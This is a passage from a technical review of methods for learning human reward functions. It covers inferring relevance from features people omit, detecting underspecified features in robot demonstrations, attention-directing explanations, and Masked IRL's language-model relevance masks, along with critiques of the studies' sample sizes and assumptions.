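Swapping all the unmentioned features reverses their contribution, s, and leaves the named features' contribution, d, unchanged, so the difference becomes d − s. The original label becomes wrong only if s is greater than d, meaning that the unmentioned features favoured the chosen option more strongly than the named ones did. If the unmentioned features were irrelevant, s is zero and the swap doesn't change the difference. If they favoured the rejected option, s is negative and the swap increases A's lead.

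In the two cases below, the person's true reward is twice the flavour score plus the smell score. In both cases, they choose A and mention only flavour.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, original | Flavour 3, smell 2 | Flavour 1, smell 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Case 1, smell swapped | Flavour 3, smell 1 | Flavour 1, smell 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
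| Case 2, original | Flavour 2, smell 5 | Flavour 1, smell 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Case 2, smell swapped | Flavour 2, smell 1 | Flavour 1, smell 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

In case 1, the person would still choose A after the swap. In case 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they would choose B 88% of the time, but the new label is A. A reward model with exactly the right weights would have a penalty of 2.13 on that pair, so training would move it away from the correct answer.

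Case 2 can arise even when the person is careful and honest. Flavour has the larger weight, so it is a natural answer to "what matters to you?", but smell decided this choice because the mushrooms differed so much in smell. Small omissions can also add up. If the named feature contributes 2 and five unmentioned features contribute 0.5 each, then s is 2.5 and swapping all five reverses the preference.

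Swapping only some of the unmentioned features can fail even when swapping all of them works. Suppose the named feature contributes 1 and two unmentioned features contribute +3 and −3. Swapping both unmentioned features leaves a difference of 1, because their contributions cancel out. Swapping only the feature that favoured A gives 1 − 3 − 3, or −5. The program uses every combination of swaps, and for all of them to keep the right label, d has to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the unmentioned contributions. This is a much stricter condition than the one for swapping all the unmentioned features together.

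All of this relies on the reward being a sum. If one feature's effect depends on another, as with a key and a lock, there is no separate d and s to compare. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into features. Someone may prefer footballs to basketballs, for example, without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

### How far to generalise from silence

People have little reason to mention a feature that is the same in both options. Someone choosing between two edible mushrooms won't mention poison, although it matters far more than flavour. Swapping the two options' values for such a feature does no harm, because the values are identical.

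Peng and colleagues also considered a broader rule that would give unmentioned features any possible value. If being poisonous takes 10 points off a mushroom's reward, this rule could make A poisonous in case 1, leave B safe, and still label A as better, although A's true reward would be 5 points lower than B's (5 − 10 = −5). Peng and colleagues therefore treat an omitted feature as irrelevant only in the comparison where the person omitted it, and only for the values the person saw. They describe this as the more cautious option and leave comparing the two rules to future work. By contrast, the program that learned from chat messages lowered the weights of unmentioned features everywhere.

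How much an omission reveals also depends on the speaker's goal. In the experiment in *How to talk so AI will learn*, 99 people advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick. They mostly named a mushroom to take when the tourist would visit only the patch in view, but mostly described how good or bad a feature was when the tourist would also visit unseen patches. A speaker thinking only of the patch in view may leave out a feature that matters everywhere else. Sumers and colleagues found that a listener that estimated how far ahead each speaker was thinking earned an average reward of 0.94 on future patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Most of the improvement came from instructions to take a particular mushroom, so the result is weaker evidence about inferring the value of features that a description leaves out.

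Such inferences can do harm when they rest on wrong assumptions about the speaker. In simulations from *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), some listeners assumed that the speaker was thinking about future patches when the speaker cared only about the present one. They did worse than listeners who took the speaker literally.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a more general result about learning from people. They distinguish a literal person, who simply does the task well, from a teaching person, who chooses behaviour that will inform the robot. They also distinguish a literal robot, which assumes that the person is literal, from a robot that expects to be taught. Writing U for how well a pair does, they showed that

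U(teaching person, robot expecting teaching) ≥ U(teaching person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, robot expecting teaching).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is by definition the best response to the type of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because a person who is teaching helps a literal robot at least as much as a literal person does. So mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

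In data from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who had been asked to teach, though the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that about 30% of those people behaved more like the model of a literal person. Verbal reasons may be more deliberate than these movements. But someone who says "flavour" because it came to mind first is not choosing their words to teach, and a program that concludes smell is irrelevant infers too much. Peng and colleagues' method limits this error by applying the inference to only one comparison, but within that comparison it treats the inference as certain.

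### Tests on mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated mushrooms with six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Each feature had three possible values. They generated six reward functions, of which two depended on one feature, two on three features, and two on all six. Their simulated users answered every question correctly and named all the relevant features. The researchers compared reward models trained on four kinds of data: choices alone, choices with per-feature answers, choices with swapped pairs, and all three together. They measured the probability that each model assigned to the truly best option.

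The full combination learned fastest, and choices alone did worst. The advantage was largest when few features mattered and the model had seen few examples. That fits the number of new pairs a description can generate, which falls as more features matter. With one relevant feature, a description can rule out the other five and generate up to 31 new pairs. With three, it can generate up to seven. When all six features matter and the user names them all, there should be nothing left to swap. But Peng and colleagues report that both the per-feature answers and the swaps helped with all three kinds of reward function, and it is unclear how the swaps could have helped when all six features mattered.

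These simulations could not test how a bad swap affects the method, because every feature the simulated users left out had a weight of zero. As a result, s was always zero and every new label was right.

The flight experiment was a harder test because it used descriptions that real people had written in Lin and colleagues' game. Flights had eight features: arrival time before a meeting, four airlines, the longest stop, the number of stops and the price. Peng and colleagues sampled 20 reward functions with their descriptions, and GPT-4 turned each description into a relevance mask. The reward model again learned faster from the full combination than from choices alone.

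Many of the omissions in these descriptions must have been misleading. Lin and colleagues drew each weight at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so on average more than six of the eight features mattered. Yet one description, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", mentions only two. The method may have worked anyway because people tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights, as Lin and colleagues observed. The named features are therefore more likely to outweigh the rest, which is the condition for a valid swap. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the full method also received simulated per-feature answers, which could account for the gain.

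Swapping can also produce impossible flights. Each of the four airlines is a separate feature, so swapping only the Delta feature between a Delta flight and a JetBlue flight gives one flight with no airline and another with two. A weighted sum can still score both, but a more complex model might learn odd patterns from them.

### Real users and their effort

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. The first group only chose between mushrooms, the second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and the third also described the important features in words. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of the six reward functions from the simulation. The reward models trained on the third group's answers did best, especially when few features mattered.

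However, the researchers gave participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. Someone with a table of points can see which features are worth no points, which makes their omissions more reliable than omissions in ordinary life.

The group that compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than the group that only made choices (p = 0.02), reported more frustration (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). The group that also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the choice-only group in difficulty (p = 0.43), frustration (p = 0.19) or time (p = 0.41). Peng and colleagues conclude from this that the richer questions do not significantly increase effort.

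A non-significant difference between two groups of 12 does not show that the effort was equal. With groups that small, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in three. Showing that effort was similar would take more people and a test designed to rule out any difference large enough to matter. The researchers also rejected responses that looked careless, such as blank answers or the same answer throughout, which may have excluded some of the people who found the task most tiring. By the paper's description, the people who wrote descriptions also made all the feature comparisons, yet they seemed to find the work easier than people who only made comparisons. Chance differences between small groups could easily produce that surprising result.

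*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long each answer takes to collect. Annotators watched pairs of videos, named whatever aspects they thought relevant, such as speed or carefulness, and said which robot did better on each. Each label took about half as long as a single overall preference, because the annotators watched each pair only once for several labels. On a task that involved moving toast to a plate, they gave about five labels per pair (1,477 labels for 295 pairs). If each label took half as long there too, each pair took about two and a half times as long as a single overall preference.

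### Beyond a fixed list of features

Peng and colleagues' method needs a list of features whose values a program can read and exchange. They point out that ambiguous descriptions are hard to match to those features. Someone who likes a mushroom because it is "bright" might mean its colour or its texture. In text, even a clearly identified quality can be hard to swap. They give the example of toxicity, which a program can't simply move from one answer to another while leaving everything else unchanged.

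Torne and colleagues avoid the list by giving their reward model the annotator's own phrase along with the video. On the toast task, annotators used 41 different labels. The loss for each pair covers only the aspects that the annotator named, so omitted aspects are treated as missing data, not as irrelevant. This loses the extra information in an omission but avoids the wrong labels that a bad swap creates. On four tasks with real robots, the method outperformed the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points. In a simulated task of putting objects into containers, its advantage over the method that used overall preferences was small when both received the same number of labels (84% success against 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points).

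Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, also infer priorities from what people omit, but without the swap. A language model turns the person's reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their reward model also represents each robot movement as a vector, which it splits into a part that points along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. These two parts correspond to the named and unmentioned features, and their contributions to the reward difference are again d and s.

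One version of the method penalises any difference between the options in the unmentioned part, which pushes s to zero. A looser version encourages d to be greater than s. Its penalty, log(1 + e^−(d − s)), equals the Bradley-Terry penalty for the pair with all the unmentioned features swapped. The method adds this to the ordinary penalty for the original pair, so the effect on the loss is the same as including the fully swapped pair, but no one has to construct it.

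The strict version did better when every choice had the same reason. In one test, the larger of two cubes was always the right one to pick up, and in the training images it was also always the same colour. When the researchers reversed the colours, a model trained on choices alone ranked 17% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the strict version and 43% for the looser one. The looser version did better in another test, where the reasons varied and the misleading feature was the background colour. It scored 79% and 90% on two tasks, against 71% and 76% for the strict version. This fits the algebra, since forcing s to zero is a mistake when features the person didn't mention also contribute to the reward.

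Hwang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method, which scored 29% on the cube test. But they adapted only the per-feature loss, so the result doesn't show how well swapping would have worked. A program with access to the true reward generated all the reasons in these experiments. When the reasons varied, the program was more likely to name features that had contributed more to the choice, and people may not choose their reasons this way.

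## Detecting features a person has failed to convey

Someone demonstrating a task can't leave a feature out the way they could when explaining a choice. A person who guides a robot's arm past a laptop has to pass it at some distance, whether or not they thought about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person is happy to have coffee near the laptop or had too much else to think about.

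If the person does care about distance from the laptop, it is an underspecified feature, meaning one that matters to them but that their teaching doesn't convey well enough. This may happen because their attention is limited, because the movement is hard to control, or because the laptop sits at the edge of the table, where few paths go near it. Most methods for learning from demonstrations treat inconsistency as a sign that a feature has little weight, so the robot would learn to ignore the laptop.

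### Weight and attention

The usual model gives a path τ a probability proportional to exp(β Σ θᵢφᵢ(τ)). Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is its weight, and β again reflects how reliably people follow their own preferences. Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate attention term for each feature:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₙθₙφₙ(τ)).

Only the product of attention and weight affects behaviour. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (a weight of 2) but ignores it (an attention of 0) has a product of zero, and so does someone who notices it (an attention of 1) but doesn't care about it (a weight of 0). The model predicts the same behaviour from both, so no number of demonstrations can tell them apart.

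This is a special case of a broader problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given some way of making decisions. For example, a person who always picks the best option acts like someone with the opposite preferences who always picks the worst. They also argue that favouring simpler explanations doesn't help, because some absurd ones are very simple. A learner therefore needs an assumption about people that it can't get from watching them. In Merker and colleagues' method, the key assumption is that people will attend to a feature when the robot asks them to.

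An earlier method, from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), kept the single β but estimated it along with the weights. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down towards the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. No set of weights makes the pushes likely, so the estimate of β falls, which suggests that the robot's list of features is missing something. Separate attention terms cover only the features on the list, so they can't reveal a missing one, though a single β can't show which of the listed features a person neglected.

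### From variance to a question

Merker and colleagues find neglected features by looking at how much each one varies. People tend to produce consistent values for features they attend to and varying values for features they ignore. According to *Shades of Success* (2026), other work on robot learning uses the same pattern to identify which variables are relevant to a task.

Suppose a person gives five demonstrations with the coffee cup. The cup's average tilt in each demonstration is 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5 degrees, and its average distance from the laptop is 10, 40, 25, 15 and 35 centimetres. The variance is the sum of squared differences from the mean, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations. That gives 10/4 = 2.5 for tilt and 650/4 = 162.5 for laptop distance.

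These two numbers are in different units, and some features vary more than others whatever the person does. The method therefore compares each variance with simulated ones. For every possible combination of features, a simulated teacher attends strongly to those features, ignores the rest and gives 20 demonstrations. The program repeatedly draws ten of these demonstrations at random and records each feature's variance. Each feature then has two reference distributions, one for teachers who attended to it and one for teachers who didn't.

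Suppose the simulations show that a tilt variance of 2.5 is ten times as likely if the teacher attended to tilt, and that a laptop variance of 162.5 is four times as likely if the teacher ignored the laptop. If all four diagnoses are equally likely at first, the calculation is as follows.

| Underspecified features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.18 |
| Tilt only | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.02 |
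| Laptop distance only | 10 × 4 = 40 | 0.73 |
| Both | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.07 |

The program picks the most likely set, which here contains only laptop distance. Irrelevant features, such as the distance from an apple, also vary widely, so a language model removes them before this step. The robot then uses a template to say "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature.

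In the last step, the program learns from both sets of demonstrations. It assumes that the person paid little attention to the laptop and a lot to everything else in the original set, and the reverse in the new set. If ten original demonstrations, analysed alone, suggest a weight of 2 for tilt and 0 for the laptop, and three new ones suggest 0 and 2, pooling them gives roughly the average over all 13, which is 1.5 for tilt and 0.5 for the laptop. Tilt would then seem about three times as important only because more of the demonstrations were about it. With separate attention terms, the program takes the tilt weight mainly from the original set and the laptop weight mainly from the new one, so both come out close to 2.

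Variance is an imperfect sign of attention. If the laptop sits in a corner that no path approaches, its distance will hardly vary even if the person ignores it. Simulations of the same scene would then show low variance with or without attention, so the test could not distinguish the two cases. The calculation also treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated, as Merker and colleagues acknowledge. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) instead has a language model name underspecified features by contrasting a demonstration with a worse path.

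### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup, and four features mattered: tilt, height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on whatever the program queried. The researchers then averaged the true rewards of the 20 test paths with the highest learned rewards.

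When the teacher had ignored one feature, the method beat asking about random features in all four cases. It also helped when the teacher had ignored two, though how much depended on the pair. When the ignored feature was height above the table, the learned reward scored well even before the new demonstrations, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be low anyway. The simulated teachers followed the same model as those used to produce the reference distributions, and they either attended strongly to a feature or ignored it completely. Real people behave less predictably, so the features they neglect are probably harder to detect.

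Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm by moving it with their hands. Before giving new demonstrations, participants either received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was uncertain about. Everyone tried all three conditions. The underspecified feature was distance from the person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task.

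When people received the explanation, their new demonstrations raised the reward score by an average of 0.021, only about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. The explanation's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

In this comparison, the program used separate attention terms only for demonstrations that followed an explanation, because only an explanation justified assumptions about what people were attending to. When the researchers removed the separate terms, the score with explanations fell by 0.017, to about the level of the other two conditions. When they used separate terms in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the score with explanations was still slightly higher. Most of the measured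 benefit therefore depended on how the program weighted the demonstrations. The explanations justified that weighting, but the study doesn't show that they made the demonstrations themselves more informative, nor can it rule that out with only 12 participants.

Most participants said they had emphasised the feature named in the explanation, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem. They also became less consistent about the other features. For example, when the robot asked about distance from the person, average laptop distances varied 3.4 times as much between participants as without guidance. This fits the assumption that people would attend mainly to the named feature.

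But the average value of the named feature barely changed. On the feature scale, where higher values mean farther away, distance from the person went from 0.412 without guidance to 0.418 with the explanation, and laptop distance from 0.378 to 0.380. The spread between participants grew much more, from 0.022 to 0.099 for the person and from 0.062 to 0.137 for the laptop. Merker and colleagues attribute this to the wording. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to stay as far away as possible, while others took it as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. Naming a feature doesn't make clear what to demonstrate about it, and the researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

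The study also didn't test whether the new demonstrations could reveal indifference, the hardest part of the original problem. The experimenters told participants in advance, and again before each condition, that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay near the table, and avoid electronics and people. Nobody had a reason to be indifferent to the laptop, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the results only concern correcting inattention. Someone who doesn't mind coffee near the laptop might still keep the arm away from it after being asked to focus on it. Merker and colleagues propose asking first whether the feature matters, much like the yes-or-no questions that earlier robots asked.

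### Making the correction clearer

A new demonstration still changes many features at once. Moving a robot's arm away from a laptop may also lengthen the arm's path, tilt the cup it holds and bring it closer to a person. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for people who push a robot's arm during a task. Its program assumes that each push is meant to correct only the feature most correlated with the correction, and updates only that feature's weight. This reduces what the paper calls unintended learning.

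Another solution is to let the person change the objects' positions instead of the robot's movement. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, replay the robot's path in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the objects until the path is acceptable. If the person moves only one object, only that object can explain why the path became acceptable. In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When trained on corrections to the arm's movement, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. One model learned approximately the right rule from movements of the laptop, but the others avoided too wide an area or failed to connect the rule with the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would use this method.

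People can also learn to give better demonstrations. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) had ten beginners practise with virtual cues for the path, grip and speed, and ten others practise without them. After the researchers removed the cues, robots that learned from the first group had a success rate at handling blocks that was 63 percentage points higher on average. Two months later, the first group's robots were still ahead on new tasks, by 24 points at avoiding an obstacle and 39 points at picking up fruit. The cues taught people to move in ways this robot could learn from, but did not address which features mattered to those people.

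### Asking for choices instead

Asking for more demonstrations gives more work to someone who already found the task difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the diagnosis from their earlier method, but have the robot show the person two paths and ask which one they prefer.

The standard approach, described in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), uses the demonstrations to form a belief about the weights and then refines it with choices. But if the person neglected the laptop, the robot may start with high confidence in the wrong weight for it and must use its first questions to correct the error. Merker and colleagues first edit the belief to produce what they call an informed prior. Here is an invented example, with each belief written as a mean and standard deviation.

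| Feature | Diagnosis | Belief from demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Well taught | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Laptop distance | Underspecified | 0.05 ± 0.10 | Flat |
| Apple distance | Irrelevant | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.11 |

The informed prior keeps the belief about tilt learned from the demonstrations. For the laptop, it is flat, so all values within the allowed range are equally plausible. If the laptop's true weight is 0.6, the belief from the demonstrations is 5.5 standard deviations off, but the flat prior doesn't penalise that value. For the apple, the prior is centred on zero, and its width depends on how consistently a language model calls the feature irrelevant. The 0.11 in the table assumes that the model does so in nine answers out of ten.

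The robot then asks the question with the highest expected information gain, a rule that Merker and colleagues take from *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). It can be written as

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the weights),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The average is over all the plausible sets of weights. Suppose it is equally likely that the laptop matters a lot or not at all, and two paths differ only in their distance from it. If the laptop matters, the person chooses the farther path with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.5. The overall probability is 0.725, which has an entropy of 0.85 bits. The entropies for the two cases are 0.29 and 1, with an average of 0.64, so the expected gain is 0.21 bits. A pair that differs only in tilt gains nothing towards settling whether the laptop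 matters, because the person would give the same answer either way. The flat part of the prior therefore steers the robot towards questions about the laptop without a separate rule.

Merker and colleagues tested this with simulated users in two scenes, one where a robot carried coffee and one where it carried a sharp utensil near a stove. Across 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features, the informed prior scored on average 13.0% higher than standard querying after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. Its largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when distance from a person and pointing the utensil at them were both underspecified. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features scored between the informed prior and standard querying, so part of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the underspecified features.

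They also ran the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. After ten questions, the arm kept the knife away from both the stove and the cat when its reward was learned with the informed prior. With standard querying, it still moved the knife closer to whichever one the demonstrations had neglected. When the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, both approaches did similarly well, probably because the available paths varied so much in direction that useful comparisons were easy to find.

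A wrong diagnosis reduces these gains. If the program mistakes a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, it discards correct information. In the table, the estimate for tilt would drop from 0.60 to zero, and the robot would have to relearn it through questions. This happened in the coffee simulation, where the informed prior sometimes started with a lower score than a version that knew the true diagnosis. The opposite mistake may be harder to fix. If the program wrongly treats the laptop as well taught, it keeps a confident but incorrect estimate and is unlikely to ask about it. The program also doesn't update its diagnosis as answers come in, which the researchers list as a limitation.

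### Directing attention, and its cost

Choices have the same ambiguity as demonstrations. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that people may split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good or because an important difference is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward from attention and default tendencies, such as favouring whichever option comes first.

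Low attention also increases the number of answers needed. By Xing's formula, finding the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least four answers if the reward difference and the attention term are both 1. If the attention term falls to 0.1, it takes at least 325. Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but people look carefully only when comparing B with C. They might choose A over B 57% of the time, A over C 57%, and B over C 82%. The majority is right in each comparison, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, with scores of about 0.9 for B, 0.8 for A and zero for C.

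Choosing better questions doesn't fix this unless people also pay more attention to the answers, so Merker and colleagues add an explanation that names the underspecified feature and asks the person to focus on it when comparing the paths. They set the attention terms for all other features to zero in the choice formula.

In simulation, when one feature was underspecified, scores with the informed prior and an explanation peaked after a few questions and then declined. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. Suppose tilt and laptop distance both have a true weight of 0.7. If every answer is about the laptop, the estimated weight of laptop distance may grow to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for tilt. The robot then treats distance from the laptop as at least three times as important as not spilling the coffee, and no answer corrects this because the simulated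 user no longer considers tilt. Adding explanations to standard querying did worse still, with scores settling below those of standard querying alone. In that case, the answers also gave no direct information about irrelevant features, so false beliefs about them remained.

Real users may not follow the instruction so completely. If someone rejects a path because the cup tips over, a program that assumes they considered only the laptop will draw the wrong conclusion. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus once the robot has learned enough about the named feature, but leave open when to do so and whether changing the instruction would confuse people.

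### Choices by real people

In the user study, 12 people answered ten questions in each of two tasks with neither the informed prior nor the explanation, with each alone, and with both. Both the prior and the explanation improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). They helped by similar amounts when used alone.

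The explanation also improved standard querying in this study, which it had not done in simulation. This may be because the simulated users weighed every feature in exactly the right proportions unless the robot told them to focus. Real people find it hard to weigh features that precisely, so they have more to gain from the explanation.

The researchers again told participants the four objectives beforehand, used the correct diagnosis in every condition, and took the initial demonstrations from a simulated teacher. The study therefore shows what the prior and explanation can add when the diagnosis is right and people already know the objectives, but it doesn't test the whole process from a person's own imperfect teaching to the final reward.

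Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer and better understood the questions' purpose. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, their workload averaged about 17 with explanations and 25 without. In the earlier study with the real arm, explanations made no significant difference to workload. But participants didn't clearly prefer having explanations in either study. One participant in the later study wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves.

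Merker and colleagues also compared the explanation conditions across the two studies to see whether choices take less effort than demonstrations. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for moving the arm (p = 0.002). Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for demonstrating, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.205), and the averages were 20.1 and 22.7 without physical demand. Choosing clearly saves physical effort, but the evidence that it is mentally easier is weak. The two studies also had different participants doing different amounts of work, with each workload score covering 20 choices in one study and six demonstrations plus practice in the other.

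## Turning instructions into relevance masks

People often talk while they teach. Someone guiding a robot's arm around a laptop may add "stay away from the laptop", which takes a second and names the feature that the demonstration leaves unclear. But the robot's input may be only a list of coordinates, with no entry for distance from the laptop. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to connect the words to the coordinates. IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

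### From a sentence to 19 ones and zeros

In their task, a robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table, past a laptop and a person. At each moment, 19 numbers describe the scene: the gripper's position (3) and rotation (9), the positions of the person (3) and the laptop (3), and the height of the table (1). The language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a description of all 19 numbers. For each number, the model has to explain whether the robot needs to pay attention to it, then assign a 1 if so or a 0 if not. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct relevance mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and 13 zeros.

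The researchers also put some geometry into the prompt. For example, they tell the language model to consider horizontal distance for a bulky object such as a person, and they explain how to find the rotation numbers that show whether the mug is upright. The masks therefore depend partly on the researchers' knowledge of the task.

A mask records which dimensions matter but not how they matter. For example, "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" have the same mask. The reward model learns the difference from the demonstrations and from the sentence, which it also receives as input.

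### A penalty for using unmarked dimensions

Let r(s | ℓ) be the learned reward for state s under instruction ℓ. Ordinary training adjusts r to make the demonstrated paths probable under the usual exponential model. Masked IRL adds a second loss. For every state and every unmarked dimension j, the program adds a random number between 0 and 1 to that dimension alone, which gives a changed state s⁽ʲ⁾, and measures how far the reward moves:

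L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

Here m_j is the mask's value for dimension j, so marked dimensions contribute nothing. Training minimises L_IRL + λ L_mask, where L_IRL is the ordinary loss. The researchers set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 for the real arm.

Suppose the instruction is "stay close to the table", and every demonstrated path is both lower and further to the left than the alternatives, by equal amounts. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, the demonstrations determine only the total of the weights, as in the wolf table. Suppose that total is 2, and the mask marks height but not sideways position. The noise averages 0.5, so on average it changes the reward by half the weight on sideways position.

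| Weight on height | Weight on sideways position | Fit to the demonstrations | Average penalty per state | Penalty × λ, with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Same | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Same | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | Same | 1 | 10 |

Training therefore favors the first row. The noise separates features that always agree in the data, much as swapping unmentioned features does for preference pairs. The noise can also produce impossible scenes, since adding 0.7 to one entry of a rotation matrix usually means it is no longer a rotation.

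### Why not delete the unmarked dimensions?

A simpler method is to set every unmarked dimension to zero before the input reaches the reward model. This works well when the mask is perfect, but if the language model gives a 0 to a dimension that matters, the reward model can't use it.

Suppose it wrongly leaves height unmarked, and each demonstrated path differs from a single alternative only by being one unit lower. After deletion the two paths look identical, so the reward model gives the demonstrated one a probability of 0.5 however many demonstrations it has. Under the penalty, it can still put a weight w on height, at a cost of 10 × w/2 = 5w if each path counts as one state. The published formula adds up the ordinary loss over all the demonstrations but averages the penalty, so with n demonstrations the total is

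n log(1 + e^−w) + 5w.

With ten demonstrations or fewer, the best weight is zero and the wrong mask outweighs the data. With 20, the best weight is log 3, or 1.1, and the demonstrated path gets a probability of 0.75. With 100, the weight rises to 2.9 and the probability to 0.95. Extra data can outweigh a wrong mask, but it doesn't weaken a correct one in the same way. In the table above, moving all the weight to height doesn't worsen the fit, however many such demonstrations there are.

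The opposite mistake, a 1 for something irrelevant, affects both methods alike. Neither then stops the reward model from relying on that dimension.

### What the experiments found

Hwang and colleagues defined people's preferences using five features of the arm's behaviour: its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. For each feature, a simulated person could want more, want less or not care. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one where the person cares about none of the features. They trained reward models on 40 of these preferences and briefly retrained them on 30 new ones. They then tested how often each model picked the better of two unseen paths, with the objects in new positions.

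Masked IRL matched or beat a reward model that received the same sentences but no masks. It did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, while the model without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many to perform comparably. A version that deleted the unmarked dimensions needed up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL, so most of the saving comes from having a mask at all, and the penalty adds a smaller amount. These are best-case figures from a simulation in which the researchers wrote the instructions to match the true rewards. The researchers don't specify whether the figures come from the language model's masks or from the perfect masks they also tested.

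Deletion did poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, as expected from the calculation above. The researchers think wrong zeros were the likely cause, but their check of the masks doesn't confirm this. For clear instructions, the masks included every relevant dimension, and the only errors were irrelevant dimensions marked as relevant, which made up 21% of those marked. But the check covered only preferences about a single feature, and masks for longer instructions may well have missed relevant dimensions.

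Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations by moving the real arm by hand, 24 for each of 50 preferences. These preferences were assigned to them and were not their own. From a set of test paths, the researchers took the one each reward model scored highest and measured how far it fell short of the best one. For preferences the models hadn't been trained on, this shortfall was 59.4% smaller with Masked IRL and perfect masks than with no masks, and 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks.

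### When the instruction is vague

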